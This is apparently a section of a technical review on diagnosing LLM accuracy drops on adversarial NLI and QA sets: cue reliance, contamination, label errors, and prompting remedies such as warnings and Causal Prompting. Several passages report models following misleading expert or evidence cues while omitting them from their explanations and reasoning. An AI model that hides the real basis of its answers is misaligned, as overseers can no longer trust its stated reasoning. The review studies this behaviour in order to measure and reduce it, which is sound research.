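A prompting method that loses accuracy on an adversarial set may have followed the cue, but the drop has at least six other possible explanations. The adversarial items may be harder, or some of their labels may be wrong. The text may be unnatural, or the added material may distract the model. The model may prefer one label whatever the input. It may also have seen the original test items during training, which would raise its original score and lead to a drop on any new wording.

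The pattern of errors can often distinguish these explanations when total accuracy can't. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only cause of the drop. "Neutral text" is a control phrase without the cue, such as "and green is green".

| Explanation | Errors only on cue-opposed items | Answers move to the cue's label | Below chance on cue-opposed items | Equal fall on all items | Recovery when neutral text replaces the cue |
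|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the cue | Yes | Yes | If the model usually follows the cue | No | Yes |
| Harder items | No | No | No | If both kinds are equally hard | No |
| Wrong labels | If the wrong labels are all there | No | If most labels there are wrong | If the wrong labels are spread evenly | If the cue's text changed the correct labels |
| Unnatural text | No | No | No | Yes | No |
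| Distraction | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Preference for one label | If that label is always wrong there | If unusual text strengthens the preference | If the preference is strong | No | No |
| Familiarity with the original set | No | No | No | Yes | No |

The strongest evidence that a model relies on a cue is that its answers move to the cue's label and move back when neutral text replaces the cue, because no other explanation predicts both changes. The other patterns are weaker evidence. For example, a model that always gives one label can also score below chance. Real results usually match several rows of the table at once, so it is often useful to estimate how much of a drop the cue explains.

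### Two methods with the same drop

Suppose a tester has 200 NLI pairs without negation words. In 100 of them the premise contradicts the hypothesis, and in the other 100 it entails it. Adding "and green is not red" to every hypothesis makes the contradictions cue-aligned and the entailments cue-opposed, without changing any correct label. The tester also makes a control version with "and green is green". These are invented numbers of correct answers for two prompting methods:

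| | Original | "and green is not red" | "and green is green" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, 100 cue-aligned | 90 | 95 | 89 |
| Method A, 100 cue-opposed | 90 | 55 | 88 |
| Method B, 100 cue-aligned | 90 | 75 | 76 |
| Method B, 100 cue-opposed | 90 | 75 | 75 |

Accuracy falls from 90% to 75% with both methods, but only method A relies on the cue. Its accuracy rises slightly when the negation word points to the right answer and falls 35 points when the word points to a wrong one. In the second case, the control phrase lowers accuracy by only 2 points, so the negation itself seems to cause the other 33. Method B's accuracy is equally low with either phrase, as you would expect if any added clause disrupts it.

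The wrong answers should be consistent with this. For example, method A might answer "contradiction" for 5 of the entailed pairs in their original form, 42 with the negation phrase and 6 with the control phrase. If method B's numbers are 5, 13 and 12, its extra errors are spread over both wrong labels and don't depend on the negation.

With only 100 items of each kind, method A's two scores with the negation phrase differ by 40 ± 11 points, and method B's differ by 0 ± 12. The test clearly shows that A relies on the cue, but B could still rely on it a little.

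### Controls for difficulty, labels and wording

Human accuracy is a useful check on difficulty, as it was for HANS. A tester can also apply the same edits to easy and hard items and compare their effects at each level. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) used this design to measure how often errors inserted into Gemma 2 9B's written reasoning carried through to its answers. That rate differed between number errors and text errors by 2.6 points on easy arithmetic and by 45.9 points on hard arithmetic. Comparing text errors in easy problems with number errors in hard ones would have shown a large difference, but not whether it came from the type of error or the difficulty of the problem.

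To check for wrong labels, people who don't know the intended labels can relabel a sample, and the tester can recalculate the drop on the items where the two labels match. The sample should include items that the model got right. Otherwise the check will remove only the label errors that lowered the model's score, and the corrected score will be too high.

The labels in the original set also need checking, because wrong labels lower a good model's score there and make the drop look smaller than it is. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) started with 5,700 questions from MMLU-Redux, a re-checked version of MMLU, and excluded 420 because of annotated errors.

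Almost any change to the wording can lower accuracy somewhat. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) reports that random changes to a prompt's wording that contained no cue lowered the accuracy of all seven models tested. The relative drop was 7% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 36% for Gemma 2 2B, a small model. The 10% drop for Llama 3.2 1B was not statistically significant. A tester who compares edited items only with unedited ones could mistake such a drop for reliance on a cue.

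Unnatural wording and distraction are harder to separate, because adding neutral text can cause both. Rewriting the addition fluently should restore accuracy if unnatural wording caused the drop. If distraction caused it, the model should still make errors, and some of them should use the added material, such as subtracting an irrelevant number.

Sometimes a model shows a preference for one label only after the items are edited, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro did when Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted the nouns. Checking only the original set would miss such a preference, so it is safer to measure it on items with neutral edits.

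### Familiarity with the original test set

Test-set contamination means a model's training data included test items or related material. *Excess Separability* (2026) distinguishes exact copies of an item, paraphrases, the document behind an item, and later discussion of the benchmark. Each can raise the score by a different amount. Madaan and colleagues searched the training text for matching word sequences, which finds exact copies but can miss paraphrases.

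If contamination explains a drop, accuracy should fall after any rewording, whether or not the new wording contains the cue. The size of the drop also has a limit. If a model has memorised a share m of the original items and would otherwise have accuracy a, memorisation adds at most

m × (1 − a)

to its score. With 10% of the items memorised and 80% accuracy otherwise, that is only 2 points, because the model would have got most of those items right anyway.

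*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found matching text for 13.8% of 513 MMLU questions and estimated that contamination raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points, depending on the category. Six models lost an average of 7 points on 100 questions reworded to refer to things indirectly. Contamination could explain part of that drop, but indirect wording may also make a question harder. The drop was nearly 20 points in law and ethics, but the 100 questions covered six subjects, so each subject can't have had many.

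The same study also tested whether models could fill in missing parts of the questions, and this test flagged 72.5% of the questions on average. The large difference from 13.8% could mean that the text search missed a lot, or that the missing parts were easy to guess. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis had the second problem in their first version of such a test, where Qwen3.8-27B recovered 43 to 70% of the hidden words in sentence-pair tasks. Many of those words also appeared in the other sentence, so the model could copy them. When they hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the item, the rate fell to 23 to 35%.

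*How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) describes a proposed remedy of running the same test on matched text the model can't have seen and setting the threshold by how often that text passes. The reverse error is also possible, because a short period of reinforcement learning can hide contamination from earlier training.

The best control is to write new items after the model's training data ends. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did this with Wikipedia text from after 1 September 2026, making 168 NLI pairs in the style of MNLI and 148 pairs without MNLI's best-known cues in the hypotheses. When they deleted the nouns, all eight language models kept more of their above-chance accuracy on the MNLI-style pairs (50 to 75%) than on the others (37 to 57%). When they left only nouns and verbs, which removes words like "not", all seven models they tested this way kept less on the MNLI-style pairs (42 to 59%)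 than on the others (62 to 74%).

Memorisation can't explain this, because the pairs were new. A simple difference in difficulty can't explain it either, because that should favour the same style under both edits. The evidence is imperfect because most pairs had only one human label and the hypotheses without cues were also longer.

A search of OLMo's public training data found text from 21% of the premises in the older MNLI items. Across MNLI and ANLI, the open-weight models handled edits about equally well whether or not an item's premise was found there. Of 80 comparisons, 7 were statistically significant, some in each direction, and about 4 would be expected by chance alone.

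The new pairs also show that a model can be able to use a cue without needing it. With the full text, the models correctly answered 93 to 98% of the pairs without cues. Deleting words tests whether the remaining cues are enough to answer correctly, but it doesn't show that a model relies on those cues when it can read the whole text.

If the adversarial set was in the model's training data, this contamination can hide a drop. HANS has been public since 2019, so a small drop on it today is weaker evidence of robustness than the same drop on new items.

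### What a matched pair identifies

A matched pair consists of an item and an edited version of it. Let Yᵢ be 1 if the model gives the cue's label on item i and 0 if it doesn't. The effect of the edit on that item is

Yᵢ(with the edit) − Yᵢ(without the edit)

A tester can run the same model on the original and edited versions of every item. The average difference in accuracy between the two is therefore the causal effect of the edit on this model's accuracy, under this prompt and these settings.

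Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, added a sentence to 2,116 multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. The sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Without it, the models already chose that option about 22% of the time, partly because they favoured early options. Treating the full rate with the sentence as its effect would therefore have overstated the effect by about 22 percentage points.

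Testing more versions of each question can show how different cues affect a model's answers. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) used five versions of each of 8,627 questions. One version had no cue. The other four each added one of these cues: made-up medical evidence, true medical evidence, a bare assertion that a wrong option was correct, or a bare assertion that the right option was correct. The table shows how often three reasoning models chose the wrong option that the cue supported.

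| Model | False evidence | False assertion |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 63% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% |

The first model's accuracy fell from 47% without a cue to 13% with a false assertion. Accuracy alone does not measure the cue's full effect, because a model that was already wrong can switch to the wrong answer that the cue supports.

Experts are often right, so following an expert's opinion isn't always a mistake. How much an asserted answer swayed the models depended on its source. The rate at which GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option rose by 71 points when an authority asserted it, by 53 when an unnamed source did, and by only 4 when the patient did. A tester therefore can't measure the effect of an asserted answer once and apply the result to every prompt.

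If an edit changes several properties at once, a matched pair also can't show which one mattered. In a later part of Eftekharizadeh's study, the model had to explain a fixed answer, (X), while the expert's choice changed from (X) to another option. This changed both the option the expert named and whether the expert agreed with the answer, so any effect could come from either. Even an edit that changes only one property doesn't show how the model processed the cue, or whether it follows other cues that the tester didn't change.

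### What the model says about its reasons

It is easy to ask a model why it chose an answer, but an explanation that omits the cue is weak evidence that the model didn't rely on it. When Eftekharizadeh asked the three models to explain their answers, they cited the expert in only 0.4 to 6.4% of cases. In the medical study, the two models with visible reasoning mentioned the cue in 81 to 98% of their reasoning traces, but much less often in their final responses. GPT-5.4 chose the falsely asserted option in 61% of the cases where its response didn't mention the assertion.

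A model's mention of a cue doesn't prove that it used the cue, because it may bring up the cue in order to reject it. Qwen3-8B mentioned the expert in 16.7% of the cases where it resisted the expert's choice, but in only 3.1% of the cases where it followed that choice.

Researchers disagree about what omitted hints imply about chain of thought in general. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, count them among their evidence that written reasoning often misrepresents how a model reached its answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that the reasoning may just be incomplete, since a short text can't list every influence. They sampled many responses to each question and looked at those that followed the hint. When the hint was a professor's suggestion, the chance that at least one of 16 such responses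 from Gemma 3 4B mentioned it was close to 90%. The chance stayed below 50% for two Llama models, and extra samples hardly raised it when the hint was in metadata or in marks beside the answers.

The 90% figure is less reassuring than it sounds. If each response had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 responses would mention it about 89% of the time, but someone reading a single response would usually see no mention of it. Zaman and Srivastava have stronger evidence from a separate analysis, in which part of an unmentioned hint's effect passed through the written reasoning. The reasoning can therefore affect the answer without naming the cue.

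This disagreement does not matter much for explaining an accuracy drop, because both sides first add or remove a hint to establish that it changed the answer, and then check whether the model mentioned it.

### Early commitment to an answer

If a cue gives a model its answer, the model might settle on that answer before it reasons much. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, tested this by forcing models to answer after each reasoning step and measuring how concentrated their answer probabilities were. They counted a response as a shortcut if it was right with a hint and wrong without it, or if it satisfied only a faulty grading rule. Answer probabilities usually became concentrated earlier in shortcut responses than in others.

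The signal worked much better on some tasks than others. Zhang, Liu and colleagues report the probability that a randomly chosen shortcut response scores higher than a randomly chosen faithful one, where 0.5 is chance. For Qwen2.5-3B, this was 0.87 on mathematics when training had taught the model to use a hidden hint, but only 0.64 on code with a professor's suggestion. All the models they tested had 3 or 4 billion parameters, and they had planted the hint or the faulty grading rule themselves.

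Models can also commit to an answer early when no cue has been planted. On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, Boppana and colleagues could predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b from internal activations early in the reasoning. On the much harder GPQA Diamond questions, the predictions improved more gradually. A detector that flags early confidence may therefore flag easy questions even without a cue, so a fairer test would compare the same question with and without the cue.

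A cue can also take effect late in a reasoning trace. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 traces in which the 14B model had followed a false cue without mentioning it. They cut each trace at several points, appended the first part to the question with the cue removed, and had the model finish it 30 times. The probability of the cue's answer typically reached 50% about a third of the way through the trace when the cue was false evidence, and about 72% of the way through when it was a bare assertion. The sample is small and comes from one model, and some of the late rise may occur because the model is nearing its conclusion anyway. Still, the result suggests that a detector based on early confidence could miss bare assertions, the cue that misled the models most.

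### Internal features

Internal evidence can show where a cue might act, but it needs to be paired with behavioural controls. The 2026 study *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* used both. In one task, models read 26 statements about members of a larger community and 13 about members of a smaller one. The same proportion described good behaviour in each case (18 of 26 and 9 of 13). When the models then chose which community to take a teammate from, nine models picked the smaller one 15% of the time on average, compared with 46% for people.

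The researchers treat 50% as the unbiased answer, which is debatable. If every rate of good behaviour is equally likely beforehand, the expected rate after g good statements out of n is (g + 1)/(n + 2). That gives 67.9% for the larger community and 66.7% for the smaller one, so a careful reasoner could always choose the larger.

One of their control tests answers this objection. They lowered the larger community's record to 16 good statements out of 24, which made the smaller one the better choice by the same formula, but GPT-5.2 still chose the smaller one only 31% of the time. When both communities had the same number of statements and the same proportion of good ones, the models mostly split their choices much more evenly. Together, these results are good evidence that the models were using the amount of information as a cue.

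The researchers studied three open-weight models with sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into features that people can try to interpret. They compared the features with and without a reminder not to infer unsupported connections, then added the ten largest differences back into each model when it ran without the reminder. This raised how often the models chose the smaller community from 17% to 35% in Llama 8B, from 28% to 57% in an 8B DeepSeek model and from 11% to 32% in Gemma 2 9B.

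So these features can change the answer, but they needn't be what caused the original bias, because pushing a model towards caution could change its choice in some other way. Eftekharizadeh shows that such results can mislead without the right control. In one model, a direction in the activations accounted for about 95% of the variation linked to the option named by the cue, and changing the activations along it affected the model's explanation more than changing them along a random direction. But a direction fitted to scrambled cue labels produced 61 to 76% of the same effect. Steering with features from a scrambled comparison would also be a useful check on the illusory-pattern result.

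### Do constructed drops predict failures in use?

Cue-opposed items make up a much larger share of an adversarial set than of most users' inputs. Suppose a cue occurs in 10% of real inputs, and a model is 33 points more accurate on cue-aligned inputs than on cue-opposed ones, as GPT-4 was on HANS. If the cue went from pointing to the right answer 90% of the time to 70%, the model's overall accuracy would fall by 0.1 × 0.2 × 33, or about 0.7 points. Accuracy would fall much more for a user whose inputs were mostly cue-opposed. Predicting failures in use therefore requires knowing how often the cue occurs in users' inputs, how often it points to the wrong answer, and how strongly the model follows it.

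In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied how real prompts change, using WildChat, a collection of a million user prompts to OpenAI models. They fine-tuned three base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on prompts from particular periods, user groups or places. GPT-4o then compared each model's responses with those of a model fine-tuned on data from the same setting as the test prompts, and judged which response was better.

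| Change in prompts | Similarity of prompts (random samples: 0.96) | Losses | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

On average, the judge preferred the better-matched model's response 73% of the time. This loss rate is not an accuracy drop, and it doesn't show how large the difference between the responses was. How much the prompts changed doesn't predict the losses well either, since prompts from different user groups were the most similar but led to almost as many losses as prompts from different places. The losses may be smaller for prompts from different time periods partly because the better-matched model's training data also covered the earlier period, so the two models had seen many of the same kinds of prompt.

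These results are a reason to test models on prompts from their users, but they don't involve any known cue. No published study seems to have measured accuracy drops on both constructed test sets and natural data for the same prompted models. Measuring both for a few dozen models would show whether the ones that lose the most accuracy on sets like HANS also fail most often in use.

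## Choosing prompts that reduce reliance on misleading cues

The simplest way to make a model rely less on misleading cues is to warn it about them. A prompt writer can also explain the answers in the demonstrations, make the demonstrations resemble the test items, or have the model sample many chains of thought and compare them. All of these methods have raised accuracy on adversarial data for some models, though sometimes accuracy on ordinary data rose at least as much.

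### A warning about spurious features

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* tests a warning on multiple-choice questions about images. The researchers began with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o got wrong. GPT-4o and then human annotators picked out 194 errors that a misleading feature seemed to have caused, such as an umbrella in a sunny scene when the question is about the weather. For each error, an image generator made ten pictures with the feature and ten without it. The researchers kept the 124 questions on which at least one of three models scored at least 30 points lower when the feature was present.

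The warning tells the model that some features of the image may be spuriously associated with some of the options. It asks the model to describe those features and then answer without using them. The table shows accuracy in percent on 1,240 generated images with a misleading feature and 1,240 ordinary items.

| Model and prompt | Misleading feature | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answer only | 42.9 | 80.5 |
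| GPT-4o, chain-of-thought | 48.4 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o, warning | 58.1 | 78.6 |
| Llama 3.2 11B, answer only | 29.8 | 69.6 |
| Llama 3.2 11B, chain-of-thought | 38.2 | 70.5 |
| Llama 3.2 11B, warning | 52.5 | 69.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, answer only | 41.8 | 70.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, chain-of-thought | 48.8 | 74.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, warning | 56.9 | 72.2 |

The paper calls the improvement from chain-of-thought prompting insignificant, although accuracy on the misleading images rose by 5 to 8 points. If all 1,240 images were independent, GPT-4o's gain of 5.5 points would be nearly three standard errors. But the images come in groups of ten that share a question, so the true uncertainty is larger.

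The warning also makes the model write something before it answers, which the answer-only prompt forbids. The difference between the warning and chain of thought, 8 to 14 points, is therefore a better estimate of what the warning itself adds.

GPT-4o's starting score is low partly because the researchers chose questions it had answered incorrectly, so almost any new prompt would probably have scored higher. But they didn't use Llama 3.2 11B or Qwen 2.5 7B to choose the questions, and the warning still raised those models' accuracy by 23 and 15 points.

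On ordinary items, GPT-4o lost 1.9 points with the warning, which is within sampling error. Even if that loss is real, the warning would pay off overall when the share of images with a misleading feature is above

loss / (loss + gain) = 1.9 / (1.9 + 15.2) ≈ 11%

Fine-tuning gains more but also costs more. After training on generated images with other misleading features, Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy rose from 42% to 76% on features it hadn't seen, but fell from 81% to 67% on ordinary items. By the same formula, this training would pay off only if about 29% of the images were misleading. A model trained only on misleading images may learn to avoid the obvious answer, which is a shortcut of its own. Adding ordinary items to the training data reduced the loss to 7 points and the gain to 23. (Other training methods avoid misleading examples altogether, as when Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious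 Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, replace the names of events with random letters.)

A warning may work less well for text. An umbrella is easy to notice and describe, but a model that matches words may not recognise word overlap as a feature to ignore.

### Explanations in the demonstrations

He, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning*, gave five models eight demonstrations each, with or without a written explanation of each label. People wrote some of the explanations, and GPT-3.5 wrote others after seeing the correct label and one human-written example for each label. The table shows average accuracy in percent on eight adversarial sets, including HANS, ANLI and PAWS.

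| Model | Labels only | Human explanations | GPT-3.5's explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 49 | 53 | 57 |
| Zephyr 7B | 60 | 58 | 66 |
| Vicuna 30B | 61 | 59 | 66 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58 | 56 | 62 |
| GPT-3.5 | 60 | 65 | 70 |

GPT-3.5's explanations helped all five models, but human-written ones helped only two. The human explanations may have been poor examples. When Zephyr 7B had them in its prompt, it wrote explanations that mostly repeated the premise and hypothesis with "if" and "then" added. With GPT-3.5's explanations, it was more likely to state how the two sentences were related.

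The explanations also have to match their demonstrations. When He and colleagues paired each explanation with the wrong sentence pair, GPT-3.5 did worse than with no explanations. Length seems to matter too. Without human examples to imitate, GPT-3.5 wrote longer explanations, and with these, four of the five models did worse on average than with labels alone. Asking for short explanations raised Mistral 7B's average across all the test sets from 46% to 56%.

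Better accuracy on adversarial sets didn't always mean a smaller drop. With GPT-3.5's explanations, Zephyr 7B gained about 7 points on both ordinary and adversarial NLI items, so its drop stayed at about 10 points. GPT-3.5's own drop shrank from 10.5 points to 5.6. The gains may be smaller for stronger models, since Honda and Oka found only small ones for GPT-4o.

He et al. also tried choosing demonstrations that resembled each test item, a common way to raise few-shot accuracy. Using sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) to measure similarity raised Zephyr 7B's accuracy on ordinary NLI from 67.1% to 77.0%, but lowered its adversarial accuracy from 57.2% to 55.6%. None of the three selection methods they tried raised GPT-3.5's adversarial accuracy. Selecting prompts by accuracy on ordinary data would therefore favor similar demonstrations, even though they can lower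 accuracy when a cue is misleading.

### Altered demonstrations

A prompt writer who knows how the test items will differ from ordinary ones can alter the demonstrations in the same way. *Noisy Exemplars Make Large Language Models More Robust* (2023) did this with GPT-3.5 and two LLaMA2 models, using grade-school math problems and yes/no questions that require multi-step reasoning. The alterations were typos, synonyms, a repeated sentence, and an intermediate result added to the question. Synonyms lowered accuracy the most, perhaps because they produced odd sentences such as one about eating "three repasts per day".

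The researchers then put eight demonstrations in the prompt and varied how many contained the same kind of alteration as the test question. Accuracy generally rose with the number of altered demonstrations, except when the alteration was typos. The researchers suggest that typos are already common in pretraining text, so the models had less to learn from seeing more of them.

These alterations are mostly distribution shifts without a misleading cue, so the result doesn't show that altered demonstrations stop a model from following such cues. The evidence on cues is mixed. Adversarial demonstrations helped GPT-3.5 on HANS in tests by Yuan and colleagues, but made Llama 2 7B worse on ordinary reviews in tests by Qiu and colleagues. Mixing altered and ordinary demonstrations seems safer than using altered ones alone, particularly for small models, but the prompt writer should still test the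 mixture on both altered and ordinary items.

### How Causal Prompting works

The more elaborate method, Causal Prompting, works without anyone naming the cue. Zhang and colleagues designed it to estimate the effect of a prompt, X, on the answer, A, excluding the association that training created between them. They use the model's written reasoning, R, as a step between X and A. U again stands for the unobserved influences from training.

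```
      U
    ↙   ↘
   X → R → A
```

In this graph, U influences the prompt X and the answer A but not the reasoning, and X affects A only through the reasoning. Under these assumptions, a two-part calculation called front-door adjustment can recover the effect of X on A without measuring U.

The first is the effect of the prompt on the reasoning. Nothing confounds the two, so it is enough to observe how often each chain of reasoning r follows the prompt:

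P(r | do(X)) = P(r | X)

The second is the effect of the reasoning on the answer. Here U does interfere, because it influences the answer and is also linked to the reasoning through the prompt. Averaging over all prompts x, according to how common they are, removes that link:

P(A | do(r)) = Σₓ P(x) P(A | r, x)

Suppose half of all prompts have full word overlap. After a given line of reasoning, a model answers "yes" 90% of the time when the prompt has full overlap and 50% of the time when it doesn't. The average is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%. The formula uses 70% for this reasoning whether or not the current prompt has full overlap, so overlap can no longer affect the step from reasoning to answer.

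Combining the two parts gives

P(A | do(X)) = Σᵣ P(r | X) Σₓ P(x) P(A | r, x)

Nobody can list every possible chain of reasoning or every prompt, so Causal Prompting approximates the two sums:

1. The model receives a few demonstrations similar to the question and writes 40 chains of thought.
2. A version of BERT turns each chain into an embedding, and a program groups the embeddings into eight clusters. The chain nearest the centre of each cluster represents it. The cluster's share of the 40 chains serves as an estimate of P(r | X).
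3. For each representative, the program searches the training data for examples with similar faulty reasoning. It puts up to three of them in a new prompt, each with its faulty reasoning and a correct version.
4. The model receives this prompt, the original question and the representative chain. It improves the chain and answers, ten times for each cluster.
5. A weighted vote combines the 80 answers. Each cluster's weight is its share from step 2.

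For example, suppose ten chains fall into two clusters, one of six and one of four. Reruns from the first cluster answer "no" 40% of the time, and reruns from the second do so 90% of the time. The score for "no" is then 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.60. If "yes" is the only other answer, it scores 0.40. If each chain instead counted as one vote for its cluster's more common answer, "yes" would win six to four. The weighted vote picks "no" because the smaller cluster is much more consistent.

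Zhang and colleagues also give a real example from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. A merchant can buy jewelry for $5,000 that will gain 2.5% in value, or gadgets for $8,000 that will gain 1.2%, and wants the larger profit. The jewelry would earn $125 and the gadgets $96. Of the 40 chains, 19 ended in $96 and 18 in $125, so self-consistency gave the wrong answer. Causal Prompting gave $125 a score of 0.755 and $96 a score of 0.1725.

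Most of that change came from the clustering. Only 18 of the 40 chains ended in $125, but the clusters whose representatives ended in $125 contained 33 chains, so at least 15 chains with a different answer counted towards $125. The later reruns did not correct either of the two representatives that ended in $96, and they lowered the score for $125 from 0.825 to 0.755. The method succeeded here because the chains nearest the cluster centres happened to be right, not because the extra demonstrations corrected any reasoning.

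### How much of the gain is robustness

The table compares Causal Prompting with self-consistency, usually the strongest baseline that Zhang and colleagues tested. Gains are in percentage points. A negative number in the last column means the accuracy drop shrank.

| Model and task | Gain on original set | Gain on adversarial set | Change in drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2, sentiment | −2.2 | 22.1 | −24.3 |
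| LLaMA2, NLI | 18.2 | 16.3 | 1.8 |
| LLaMA2, claims | 11.2 | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| LLaMA3, sentiment | −0.8 | 5.2 | −5.9 |
| LLaMA3, NLI | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| LLaMA3, claims | 2.0 | 3.2 | −1.2 |
| GPT-3.5, sentiment | 2.4 | 7.2 | −4.8 |
| GPT-3.5, NLI | 3.8 | 6.4 | −2.5 |
| GPT-3.5, claims | 3.6 | 3.9 | −0.3 |

Causal Prompting raised adversarial accuracy in all nine comparisons, but the drop in accuracy from ordinary to adversarial items shrank by more than 3 points only on sentiment. On NLI and claims, most of the improvement also appeared on ordinary items, so it looks more like a general gain in accuracy than reduced reliance on misleading cues.

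Some gains are also too small to distinguish from chance. On sentiment, LLaMA3's adversarial accuracy rose from 73.53% to 78.69%, a gain of 5.2 ± 3.4 points if the items and the two sets of scores are independent. This is probably a real improvement, although the interval is somewhat too narrow because some items are edits of the same review. On NLI, accuracy rose only from 57.16% to 58.62%, or 11 of the 754 items, which is a gain of 1.5 ± 5.0 points if the scores are treated as independent. A paired test would find this gain significant only if there were at most 31 items that one method got right and the other got wrong, which seems unlikely when both rely on random sampling.

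Causal Prompting has a threshold setting that favours it in the comparison with self-consistency. The method first checks what share of the 40 chains gave the most common answer. It runs the later steps only if that share is below the threshold, and otherwise keeps the majority answer. The main results use the best threshold for each model and task, and the study lists training and test items but no separate items for choosing the threshold. A threshold near zero would leave self-consistency's answers unchanged, so if the tester tries one, the best result can't be worse than self-consistency on the items used to choose the threshold, even if the adjustment has no real benefit. Choosing the threshold on other items and then testing it once would remove this advantage.

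Adjusting every item markedly lowered LLaMA3's accuracy on the three tasks with adversarial sets. Zhang and colleagues explain that the demonstrations show faulty and correct reasoning that usually lead to opposite labels, which can lead the model to change a right answer to a wrong one. That explanation is plausible but hard to reconcile with the idea that the adjustment removes a bias. A strong cue can make most of the chains agree on the same wrong answer, so an accurate estimate of the prompt's effect should also be useful for confident answers, which the threshold leaves unadjusted.

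Extra sampling could also explain some of the gain. Self-consistency used 40 responses per item, while Causal Prompting uses 120 for each item it adjusts. Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving self-consistency up to 100 votes and comparing the methods with equal compute on LLaMA3. Causal Prompting did better, and self-consistency stopped improving as it used more compute. More votes alone therefore don't seem to account for the difference.

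However, the cost-matched comparison doesn't give the two methods the same information. Causal Prompting searches the training data for examples of faulty reasoning and shows the model how to correct them, while self-consistency doesn't include these corrections. Self-consistency also uses demonstrations that resemble the test question, and He and colleagues found that such demonstrations could lower accuracy on adversarial data. Causal Prompting's advantage could therefore come partly from the corrections, or from replacing the similar demonstrations in its second stage. Giving self-consistency the same corrected examples would test both possibilities.

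Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, but only on mathematics and on questions that combine several facts. LLaMA3's accuracy on algebra problems fell from 62.8% to 45.1% when they counted all 80 answers equally instead of weighting them by cluster, and to 53.0% when they chose the second set of demonstrations at random. Self-consistency scored 56.6%. The weights and the search therefore matter for accuracy, but we can't tell from these tests which part, if any, reduces reliance on a cue, because none of the datasets had an adversarial version.

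### Whether the causal assumptions hold

The front-door formula is valid only if U does not influence the reasoning. This is doubtful because the training that links word overlap with "entailment" also shapes what a model writes. In Yuan and colleagues' example about the manager near the professor, Gemini Pro's reasoning treated the matching words as evidence of entailment. If most reasoning chains contain that mistake, sampling and clustering more of them won't remove it.

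The formula also requires that the prompt affect the answer only through the reasoning. But the question is still in the model's context when it generates its final answer, so a cue can affect the answer directly. In Zaman and Srivastava's analysis, only part of an unmentioned hint's effect passed through the written reasoning, which suggests that hints can have this direct effect.

Zhang and colleagues concede that they can't guarantee unbiased reasoning, and that U may influence it. They give three reasons for using the simpler graph anyway. First, they observed that models often reason correctly at the start and go wrong in the last step. In one wrong chain for the merchant problem, for example, the model calculated both gains correctly, then chose the gadgets because $8,096 is more than $5,125. But a few such cases don't show that most errors arise this way. Qu and Gomes traced errors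 from irrelevant clauses to the planning of the solution, well before the final answer. A mistake in the last step could also come from a direct effect of the question on the answer, which the graph rules out.

Their second reason is that clustering preserves different lines of reasoning, so a single biased line is unlikely to dominate. This helps only if enough chains avoid the bias, because a large biased cluster still gets a large weight. Their third reason is that demonstrations with correct reasoning can improve the chains. That may well be true, but good examples could do this in an ordinary prompt, without any causal adjustment.

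The method also doesn't compute the average that its formula requires. The second sum should run over many prompts, including ones without the cue, but Zhang and colleagues change only the demonstrations, since changing the question would change its meaning. If the question has full word overlap, so does every rerun. They also retrieve the most similar examples rather than sampling from all of them.

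It is easy to see why this matters if the whole prompt stays fixed at X. The formula then becomes

Σᵣ P(r | X) P(A | r, X) = P(A | X)

which is the ordinary probability of the answer, with any influence of U still in it. Causal Prompting doesn't reduce exactly to this, because its demonstrations do change. But a cue in the question stays in place throughout, and the average over prompts was the only step that could have removed its direct influence on the answer. So it seems best to judge Causal Prompting as a way of sampling and correcting answers, and not to treat its score as an unbiased causal effect.

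### Later versions

In *Unbiased Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to questions that come with supporting documents. They argue that this outside knowledge influences both the question and the reasoning, which creates a new source of confounding that the standard front-door formula doesn't allow for.

Conditional front-door adjustment addresses this by taking E into account at each step. The question has to stay fixed, so a language model alters the documents instead, replacing the people, places or things that matter most to the question with alternatives. The model under test then reasons about the same question with the altered documents. In one example, three of five chains from GPT-3.5 gave the wrong actress's middle name, but the adjusted score favoured the right one.

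This deals with confounding from documents the tester can observe. It still assumes that U doesn't influence the reasoning and that the question affects the answer only through the reasoning. Zhao and colleagues also drop the average over questions, because the question is fixed. In the notation used above, their formula is

P(A | do(X)) = Σₑ P(e) Σᵣ P(r | X, e) P(A | r, X, e)

The inner sum equals P(A | X, e), for the same reason as before. The remaining expression is an average over documents, which can adjust for E but not for U. The altered documents may still help test whether the answer follows the evidence, although altering them can also change the correct answer.

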